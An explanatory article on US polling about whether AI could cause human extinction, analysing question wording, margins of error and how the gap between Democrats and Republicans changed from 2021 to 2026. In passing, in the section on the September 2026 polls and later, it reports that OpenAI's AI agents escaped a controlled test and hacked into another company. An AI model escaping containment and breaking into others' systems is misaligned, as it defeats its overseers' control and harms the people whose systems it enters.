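# Party and Country Differences in Public Worry about AI Catastrophe

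## What polls about AI catastrophe measure

Polls on AI catastrophe record what the public believes about harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers have run them in the United States since at least 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They asked what long-run effect people expected from "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The Center's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 34% expected harm, including 12% who chose the answer "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". The survey is a useful baseline because it predates both ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI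 released in November 2022, and the March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause on some AI development.

Polls since then have produced figures that seem to conflict. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, found that 4% of Americans thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Opinion changed between the two polls, but figures from April 2023 alone ranged from 4% to 46%, so much of the spread must come from differences in the questions. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of this literature, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and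 when.

Extinction questions, which are about AI ending or threatening the human race, differ from general concern questions, which cover worry, excitement, benefits or drawbacks without mentioning catastrophe. The same person can be optimistic on one and pessimistic on the other. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, while 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. Answers to general concern questions can also change with small differences in how the questions are asked. A few months earlier, Monmouth University had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found only 9% expecting more good than harm. Rethink Priorities could not fully explain the difference, but suspected that both this description and its own longer list of answers contributed.

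### Worry, likelihood, importance and salience

Pollsters ask about four things under the heading of AI risk, and each produces its own number.

The most familiar measure is worry. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 American adults on April 3, 2023, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". When YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 41% were concerned. Other pollsters describe the threat differently. Quinnipiac's 73% came from a question about future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", a weaker claim than that AI will end the human race, and the poll took place after warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a poll about AI models acting on their own to harm people,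 which respondents can worry about without thinking of extinction.

People may worry about an AI catastrophe even if they think it improbable, so some pollsters ask directly how likely it is. In a follow-up YouGov poll of 1,000 adult citizens on April 7–11, 2023, 44% called it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity. That question had no deadline. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults about two time frames later that month, and 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, while 22% thought so within 50. Results also depend on which answers are counted together. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported a Politico poll that the London firm Public First ran among 2,064 adults in September 2026. In it, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so the reported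 share could be 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on the cutoff.

Questions about whether something is important or should be a priority tend to draw the highest figures. Quinnipiac found that 91% called it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who chose "very". Respondents can call any number of issues important at once, so their answers may differ little from one issue to the next. In the 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked about thirteen issues that AI might raise, from data privacy to autonomous weapons. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire* lists the share answering "very important" as between 53% and 64% for each. One of the thirteen was a critical failure of AI systems. Of the people who considered it, 37% put the chance of its happening in the United States at 60% or more, yet 74% rated the issue very or somewhat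 important.

Salience questions measure how highly people rank an issue among those that matter to them or decide their vote, so respondents must choose between issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to pick "the biggest issue facing the country today" from a list of 16, and then the second biggest. AI ranks low on questions of this type. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports both beliefs about extinction and issue rankings for the same 3,008 registered voters. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but ranked other issues higher. Another survey, reported by Gizmodo, placed AI 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen in importance more than any other.

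A low salience figure may mean that people do not quite believe their own answers on extinction. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, instead thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and he expects opinion to move fast after that. He compares it to abortion, where polls before the end of Roe v. Wade gave little sign of how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans in 2022.

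Rankings can also mislead about party differences. When a poll asks for the single most likely cause of extinction, respondents can choose AI only if they think it likelier than every other cause. Rethink Priorities found Democrats far more likely than Republicans to name climate change, and some Republicans who didn't name it seemed to choose AI instead. AI was the choice of 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats, but those percentages are weak evidence of which party fears AI more. Results also depend on how many causes respondents can choose. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which allowed up to three, 55% included nuclear war, compared with 42% in the Rethink Priorities poll, which allowed only one.

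### What "concerned" can mean

The best-known extinction question is how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. Soon after YouGov first used it, Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might be reporting how probable the event seems, how bad it would be, how anxious the thought makes them, or some blend of these. Two people who both put the chance at one in a thousand could be counted on opposite sides, if one answers "very concerned" because nothing could be worse than extinction and the other answers "not very concerned" because the chance is remote.

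In YouGov's follow-up poll, which covered nine possible causes of extinction, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Concern evidently doesn't just reflect how likely people think an outcome is. When Rethink Priorities asked about worry in daily life, 28% said they worried at least a fair amount about AI's negative effects, including under 10% who worried a lot. That question covered all harms from AI, not just extinction, so the result isn't directly comparable with YouGov's 46%. Still, it suggests that many people who express concern when a pollster raises the subject seldom think about it otherwise.

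The ambiguity made little difference to the total for AI, though. In the follow-up poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. Concern was also 46% in the April 3 poll, although YouGov rebuilt the questionnaire for the follow-up in response to criticism. It moved a question quoting fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" from just before the extinction question to after it. It also dropped an earlier question about AI overtaking human intelligence, and did not ask the 10% who called the outcome impossible how concerned they were.

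Those changes did not remove another distortion. Early in the follow-up poll, before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. When asked about specific causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race and 46% about AI doing so. The general figure should be at least as high as any specific one, because each cause is only one way humanity could end. YouGov attributes the reversal to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a specific, vivid event more probable than the broader category that contains it. Naming a cause raises reported concern, and this affects every poll question about AI causing human extinction.

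The concern question also complicates comparisons between parties. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Part of any difference over AI may therefore come from Democrats being generally readier to voice concern about technology, which the standard wording cannot separate from worry about AI in particular. Repeated word for word over the years, the concern question is more reliable for tracking changes in concern than for estimating how many people expect catastrophe. Rethink Priorities also worried that, because the subject is so unfamiliar, some answers are "pseudo-opinions" that people make up on the spot.

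### Party, ideology and vote

American pollsters sort respondents by party, ideology or past vote. Party groups are based on whether people call themselves Democrats, Republicans or independents. Many pollsters add "leaners", independents who say they feel closer to one party, which makes the party groups larger and usually less committed. Ideology groups use labels such as liberal and conservative, with moderates counted separately, so the comparison is between people nearer the ends of the spectrum. Sorting by 2024 vote compares people who voted for Donald Trump with those who voted for Kamala Harris and leaves out nonvoters. Blaze Media's account of the Politico poll uses this last method but labels the groups "right" and "left", so readers could easily mistake its figures for a comparison by party or ideology. Comparing the gap between liberals and conservatives in one poll with the gap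 between Democrats and Republicans in another does not show a trend.

The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give an answer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. Polarization is a party gap that widens over time. Showing it takes at least two polls that ask the same question, and the gap has to widen by more than chance would produce.

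### Samples and margins of error

The amount of chance error in a poll depends partly on how the pollster finds people. Most of the polls above use opt-in panels, which are online samples of people who signed up to take surveys. The Harris Poll (2026) describes recruiting registered voters from such panels and weighting the answers by age, education, party, ideology and other traits to match the population. For its April 2023 follow-up, YouGov drew a random sample of people from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and then looked for panelists who resembled them, a method it calls sample matching. In a probability sample, by contrast, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and the pollster contacts the people selected. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of this kind, with the same core questions in two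 waves of about 1,300 adults, in early and mid-2026.

Weighting can correct an opt-in panel only for traits that the pollster measures. Frequent use of AI may be a trait it misses. In YouGov's follow-up poll 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never did. If keen internet users are more likely to join online panels, those panels could overstate worry. (The difficulty grows in poorer countries, where fewer people are online.)

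Even a perfect random sample carries sampling error. Take a poll with 800 Democrats, 70% of whom are concerned, and 800 Republicans, 61% of whom are. The gap is 9 points. The variance of each share is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n the number of people, and the variances of two independent groups add. The margin of error on the gap, at the usual 95% level, is therefore

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/800 + 0.61 × 0.39/800) ≈ 0.046,

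or about 4.6 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 14 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

A change in the gap is harder to establish because both polls contribute error. The margin of error for the change is √2 times the margin for the gap in one poll, or about 6.6 points. If the gap grew from 9 points one year to 14 the next, the 5-point increase would be within that margin, and the real gap might not have changed.

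Weighting widens both margins because it makes some respondents count for more than others. CBS News gives a margin of ±2.5 points for its 2,051 adults, while the sample size alone would give about 2.2. In *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by the advocacy group AIPI, the margin for 1,007 likely voters is 4.2 points instead of 3.1. The effect can be larger within parties. In June 2026, the AP-NORC Center (2026) interviewed 878 Republicans and 1,706 Democrats in a sample that included 1,022 Jewish adults, far more than their share of the population. Its published margins are 4.6 points for Republicans and 4.1 for Democrats, which combine to about 6.2 points on the gap between the parties, compared with 4.1 from the sample sizes alone.

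The table repeats the worked example for other sample sizes, keeping the shares at 70% and 61%. It then applies AIPI's factor of 1.36 as a rough guide to the effect of weighting.

| People in each party | Margin on the gap | Margin on a change in the gap | Gap, after weighting | Change, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| 800 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 1,600 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

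A typical national poll of 1,000 people includes about 350 from each party. After weighting, that is too few to reliably distinguish a 9-point gap between the parties from no gap. The margin of error also covers only random error, and for an opt-in panel it is valid only if the weighted sample behaves like a random one.

Some changes are still large enough to pass the test. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in the latest reading. Conservatives were 3 points more likely to be concerned in 2023, and liberals are 17 points more likely in the latest reading, a swing of 20 points. Even with only 300 people in each group and AIPI's factor applied, the margin of error on that change would be about 15 points. Nearly all of the change came from liberals,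 as the share of conservatives who were concerned fell by only 1 point.

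## Republicans and Democrats on whether AI could end humanity

In 2023, YouGov found conservatives slightly more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity, and pollsters who sorted people by party or vote got similar results. From July 18 to 21 that year, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), then a new think tank, which favors deploying AI cautiously. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. WIOD's *Poll*, a radio station's summary, gives the shares as 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. In a poll of that size, a 3-point difference is well within the margin of error.

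AIPI asked only whether AI could eventually pose a threat, so someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred over the next few centuries could reasonably say yes. In the same poll, 62% of voters were concerned about AI in general and 21% were excited, while 72% wanted to slow its development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

Two months earlier, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans had found Republicans clearly more worried. According to the magazine Reason, 61% of the 4,415 adults polled said AI could threaten the future of civilization. BusinessWorld reported that 70% of 2020 Trump voters agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Biden voters. A 10-point gap in a sample that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Religion may be part of the reason. Among evangelical Christians, who vote heavily Republican, 32% strongly agreed that AI presents risks to humanity, compared with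 24% of other Christians.

### The polls of September 2026

Three years later, shortly before the September 2026 polls, AI catastrophe was in the headlines. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, a researcher quit Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20 said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

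Politicians' positions on AI only partly followed party lines. Trump said he saw no threat in AI, while Democrats called for tighter controls on its development. But Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a September 15 forum in Washington whose main speakers were Bernie Sanders, the progressive senator, and Steve Bannon, a far-right former Trump adviser.

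For the Politico poll, Public First asked 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15 how great a risk there was that AI would destroy humanity. Overall, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 15% called the risk very small, 7% saw none and 15% were unsure. Blaze Media published the answers by 2024 vote. Among both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two groups differed most on whether the risk was significant, the answer chosen by 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters. Another 29% of Harris voters and 27% of Trump voters saw a moderate risk.

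Accounts of the poll give different totals. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The Russian news agency Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives 70% and 61%, and the separate answers in Blaze Media add up to 72% and 61%. Rounding can explain a one-point difference but not quite two, because three figures that round to 17, 26 and 29 must add up to at least 70.5. One of the published numbers for Harris voters may therefore be wrong. The gap between the two groups is 9 to 11 points, depending on the account. If the sample included about 600 voters for each candidate, the margin of error on that gap is about 7 points after weighting, so the gap is probably real but could be quite small.

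Public First also asked whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks or continue it for the potential benefits. Overall, 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue, and 22% did not know. Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%. Trump voters split almost evenly, 44% to 40%, even though about six in ten of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Comparing these two groups leaves out everyone else, who were more often undecided than the 13% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters who did not know. If everyone else made up about 40% of the sample, roughly a third of them were undecided.

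YouGov's September 16 to 18 poll for CBS News asked about AI harming people, not specifically about extinction. Most adults worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and CBS News reported that views did not closely follow party lines.

In the Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who called the risks of AI very serious differed by 24 points, the widest party gap of the month. Among independents the share was 45%, closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The gap between the parties is far larger than the margin of error for any ordinary national sample. The question covers every risk people associate with AI, though, so the result alone is weak evidence about their views on extinction.

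In a Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The poll also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing harm themselves. Human misuse was the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Many people who say AI threatens human survival may therefore be thinking of bad actors, and who those bad actors are could depend on their politics. The 73% total doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats fear the same thing.

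Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing, so its figure for a pause probably includes many people who would have preferred something in between. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on what AI companies should do, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down.

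### The first polls of October

The clearest evidence on party comes from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted October 9 to 13 on Ipsos's probability-based panel. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC's report as carried by The Pulse of NH, reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, including 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. ABC asked some questions of only half the sample, but even with 380 people in each party, the 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would exceed its margin of error of about 7 points. By the time of the poll, Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and hosted technology executives at the White House, where he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

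Extinction was the least common of the five fears ABC reported. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%). Majorities of both parties saw a high risk of hacking and of job losses.

A state-level poll from the same month found much more worry among Republicans. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Data for Progress, a polling firm, and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI regulation. The survey asked whether AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity, almost the same claim AIPI tested in 2023. In Iowa, 65% of voters agreed, including 59% of Republicans. In Michigan, 61% of voters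 and 60% of Republicans agreed, and in Ohio, 60% and 54%.

### Why the gap varies with the question

The table compares the results for each party. A positive gap means Democrats were more worried. The Reuters/Ipsos and Politico rows compare people by presidential vote.

| Poll | What respondents thought | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could threaten humankind | 60% | 70% | −10 |
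| AIPI, July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| Politico, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a significant risk of this | 43% | 34% | 9 |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of this | 70–72% | 60–61% | 9–11 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
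| Economist/YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

A July poll by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 85% of Democrats, 84% of Republicans and 87% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. The university called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". The Economist/YouGov question was also about general concern, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points in that poll and 1 point in this one.

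Much of that difference comes from where each question sets the bar. Suppose that worry about AI follows a bell curve in each party, and that the Democratic curve sits slightly higher. The wording of the question fixes a cutoff, and the pollster counts everyone above it. Near the middle of the curves, even a modest distance between the parties produces a visible gap. If almost everyone in both parties is above the cutoff, or almost no one is, the gap shrinks. In symbols,

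gap = Φ(z + d) − Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the Republican share, and d is the distance between the two parties in standard deviations. Politico's results for at least a moderate risk imply a d of about 0.27. If the parties were equally far apart on Wisconsin's question, the 84% of Republicans who saw at least some risk would correspond to about 90% of Democrats, a gap of only 6 points.

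A question with a low bar can therefore hide a real difference between the parties, but that can't explain the wide gap in the Economist/YouGov poll, where 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. With the same d, about 39% of Democrats would have said so, but 53% did.

The rest of that gap probably reflects the range of risks that people had in mind, since some of the harms they associate with technology already divide the parties. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment. For both economic inequality and discrimination, the figures were 70% and 44%. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about moral values, by 75% to 63%. ABC's October poll shows a similar pattern for AI itself. Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to see a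 high risk of growing inequality, but only 13 points more likely to see a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. Someone who calls the risks of AI very serious may be thinking of electricity use or wages as much as extinction, and Democrats tend to have more of these other worries. Existing party differences also affect answers to policy questions. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

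Extinction has fewer of these associations, which probably keeps the party gap smaller. The gap was still 16 points in ABC's poll, wider than the 9-point gap in Politico's between the shares of Harris and Trump voters who saw at least a significant risk. Several things could explain the difference. ABC sorted people by party and Politico by past vote, ABC asked its question after another month of argument in which Trump had dismissed the danger, and the two pollsters recruited respondents differently. The 7-point difference could also be chance, since it is within the combined margin of error.

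Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, can further narrow the measured gap between the parties. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* covers a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity", almost twice the 27% of registered voters who told The Argument in mid-2026 that extinction was likely. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have called both outcomes likely, though the two are hard to reconcile. If a share *a* of each party agrees with any statement, the measured gap is only (1 − *a*) times the gap among everyone else. With *a* at one quarter, a 12-point gap would be measured as 9 points.

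Wording can affect how divided the parties seem over the same policy. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from two progressive lawmakers that would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligent systems. Common Dreams reports that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported it. That 9-point gap is smaller than the 14-point gap between Harris and Trump voters on Politico's pause question, although a permanent ban is more drastic. Politico's question mentioned the benefits of continuing, which may have appealed more to Republicans. Data for Progress asked whether voters supported the bill without offering a rival option, which gives them less reason to divide.

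### Whether the fear is bipartisan

News sites across the political spectrum read Politico's results the same way. The conservative Blaze Media found the two sides closer than readers might think. *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, from the left-leaning Talking Points Memo, reports little difference between the parties. Politico itself saw signs of "an emerging tech-skeptical realignment of American politics".

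If "bipartisan" means that most people in both parties share a fear, then whether the fear of AI ending humanity is bipartisan depends on how much risk people must see to count as fearful. About 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and most Republicans in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio agreed that AI could eventually threaten human survival. But only 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters saw a significant risk or worse, and in ABC's poll less than half of Democrats and less than half of Republicans saw a high risk.

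Some of the most bipartisan results also come from groups with a stake in the answer. AIPI and Guardrails Action both favor a tougher line on AI, and Republican voters' support helps them lobby Republican politicians. Both reported results for the "could eventually" wording, which people of any party can easily accept. Their numbers aren't necessarily wrong, since Politico, which isn't lobbying for a tougher line, also found a Republican majority with a question that set a fairly low bar. But the two groups' results do not show that Republicans are as worried as Democrats when pollsters ask how large the danger is.

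The fear could also be called bipartisan if Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to have it. That was close to true in the AIPI poll of 2023 but no longer is. In ABC's poll, Democrats were about 1.7 times as likely as Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. On YouGov's repeated question, liberals have become much more concerned since 2023, while conservatives are about as concerned as they were then. Still, if the two parties were the same size, more than a third of the partisans who see a high risk in ABC's poll would be Republicans, which is a large share for an issue that Trump has called a hoax.

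The tie at the top of Politico's scale suggests that some Republicans are very worried. If Harris voters were a little more worried across the board, the bell-curve calculation above would predict that about 25% of them were almost certain of humanity's destruction. Only 17% were, a bigger difference than chance would easily produce. Trump voters may be more divided among themselves, with some as alarmed as the most worried Harris voters and a larger group that sees little danger. The joint appearance by Sanders and Bannon would fit this reading. Alternatively, many of the 17% in each camp may be people who choose the most extreme answer on any scale, in which case the tie is weak evidence about either party.

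### Fear without priority

Few people who expect extinction treat AI as a voting issue. In The Argument's poll of May 29–June 3, 2026, 27% of respondents thought extinction was likely, but only about 2% of all respondents thought so and also put AI in their top two issues.

The same figures suggest that expecting extinction hardly raises the chance that someone will rank AI as a top issue. The 2% of voters who expect extinction and put AI in their top two issues are around 7% of everyone who expects extinction. The 4% who put AI in their top two but don't think extinction likely are about 5% of everyone else. Both percentages are rough because of rounding. Most voters who rank AI that highly probably have other things in mind, such as jobs or data centers.

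The poll offers some indirect support for Lakshya Jain's view that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. In most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to voters.

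People cannot experience human extinction in advance, so the nearest equivalent is a serious incident that falls short of it. One happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. It does not seem to have changed how people vote. Days before the November midterm elections, the newsletter HR NEWS (2026) reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters still did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, almost the same share as in March.

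## How the party gap has changed since 2021

The single polls suggest that Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI ending humanity, whereas in 2023 Republicans were, if anything, more worried. But those polls used different questions, and a change of wording can move a party gap by ten points or more, so questions repeated in the same words are a safer guide. The main repeated question about extinction is YouGov's, which dates from April 2023. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports a longer series, which begins in 2021 but covers AI in daily life and does not mention catastrophe.

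### YouGov's extinction question

In both of YouGov's April 2023 polls, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question on November 20 of that year, 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned. The share was lowest, at 36% of 1,110 adults, in a YouGov poll from November 27 to December 3, 2024, according to the marketing publisher MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March and 43% at the end of June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% in a poll from March 31 to April 2.

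The table sets these totals beside another question that YouGov has repeated, on whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative.

| Date of poll | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | not asked |
| November 2023 | 43% | not asked |
| March 2024 | not asked | 44% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
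| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

The extinction polls aren't perfectly comparable. The polls of April 3 and November 20, 2023 covered all adults, while the later ones covered adult citizens. The question came third in the April 3 questionnaire but thirtieth in 2026, after a list of harms that included weapons and the loss of human oversight. YouGov changed both the question order and the population in an April 2023 retest and got the same total, which suggests that such differences matter little.

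The fall to 36% is probably real. That figure is 7 points lower than in November 2023, and the margin of error on the change is about 5 points. YouGov drew a new sample in March 2025 and concern about extinction was still only 37%, so an unusual sample probably doesn't explain why both columns fell in late 2024. People also seem to have felt fairly positive about AI that winter. In the late-2024 poll, 36% thought AI had so far had a positive effect on society and 28% a negative one.

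It is much more plausible that people in both parties became less worried in 2024 than that one party caused the fall alone. Republicans made up about 31% of YouGov's weighted sample that year, so their figure for negative effects would have had to fall from 53% to about 21% to lower the total by 10 points on its own. The Democratic figure, with Democrats at 33% of the sample, would have had to fall from 35% to about 5%. On the extinction question, the figure for conservatives, roughly a third of adults, would have had to drop by around 20 points and then regain nearly all of that by 2026.

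The recovery, however, differed between the groups. By September 2026, 44% of conservatives were concerned, about the same as in 2023, while the share of liberals had risen to 61%. That increase among liberals accounts for nearly all of the 20-point swing between the two groups. YouGov asked the question at least three times in 2023, and the overall share concerned varied by only 3 points between those polls, so the choice of starting point can't explain a swing of that size.

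In April 2023, the two parties' answers looked so similar that readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, joked about it. In the thread *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, one commenter guessed that worry about extinction would eventually become a liberal issue, but didn't think this was inevitable.

That guess did not look especially good as late as the spring of 2026. In YouGov's poll of March 31 to April 2, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned about AI ending humanity. The 4-point gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 10 points, given the sample of 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans and YouGov's weighting. Results by 2024 vote were similar, with 52% of Harris voters and 47% of Trump voters concerned.

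Even that small difference arose because more Republicans (17%) than Democrats (12%) were unsure. The shares who were not concerned were almost identical, at 35% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats. Among people who gave a definite answer, 58% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats were concerned.

In September, five months after YouGov's spring poll, the gap between liberals and conservatives was 17 points. Part of the difference from the spring party gap must come from sorting people by ideology instead of party. On Pew's question, 63% of liberal Democrats are more concerned than excited, against 56% of all Democrats. If liberals in YouGov's spring poll were also 7 points above Democrats as a whole, about 59% of them would have been concerned, close to their September figure. For the spring gap to have been as wide as September's, conservatives would have had to be some way below the 48% of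 Republicans who were concerned.

The rest may be a real widening over the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company and AI safety became a campaign issue. ABC's 16-point party gap in October is consistent with this, but ABC asked about a "high risk" and had no earlier poll for comparison. It is therefore uncertain how much of the 17 points opened after April.

### Pew's question on concern and excitement

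Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Its party groups include people who lean toward each party. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited, and a positive gap means that this share was higher among Democrats.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
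| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 7 |

From 2022 to 2023, the year ChatGPT became widely known, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the party gap barely changed. The parties began to move in opposite directions only after 2023, and Republicans moved first. Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025 and by 1 more point by 2026. Democratic concern stayed at 46% until 2024 and then rose by 5 points in each of the next two years.

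The parties were a point apart in 2025, which drew attention as a sign of agreement. *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, an article in the technology newsletter Tech Brew, called the result a "rare consensus" and cited other research that had found fears of AI to be bipartisan. That was a fair description of 2025, but with the 2026 figures added, the near-tie looks more like one party's level of worry passing the other's. A single poll cannot show whether the parties have settled on the same view or are only briefly level as their views change.

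Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It has not changed significantly among moderate and conservative Democrats or among moderate and liberal Republicans. Liberals have become much more worried on both Pew's question about AI in daily life and YouGov's question about extinction. Conservatives have become less concerned about AI in daily life but remain about as concerned about extinction.

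In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats who were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 21% in 2021 to 9% in 2026, and the share who felt both equally fell from 48% to 34%. Much of the rise in Democrats' concern is therefore a loss of enthusiasm, which need not mean that they expect a catastrophe. Republicans' concern jumped in 2023, but by 2026 their answers had almost returned to 2021 levels. The share who were more concerned than excited was 49%, up from 45% in 2021, the share who were more excited was 10%, down from 14%, and the share who felt both equally was 40% in both years.

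Pew also asked in 2024 and 2026 whether AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The share of Democrats who expected fewer jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share barely changed, from 70% to 68%. Democrats went from being 12 points less likely than Republicans to expect fewer jobs to being 7 points more likely.

### Other repeated questions

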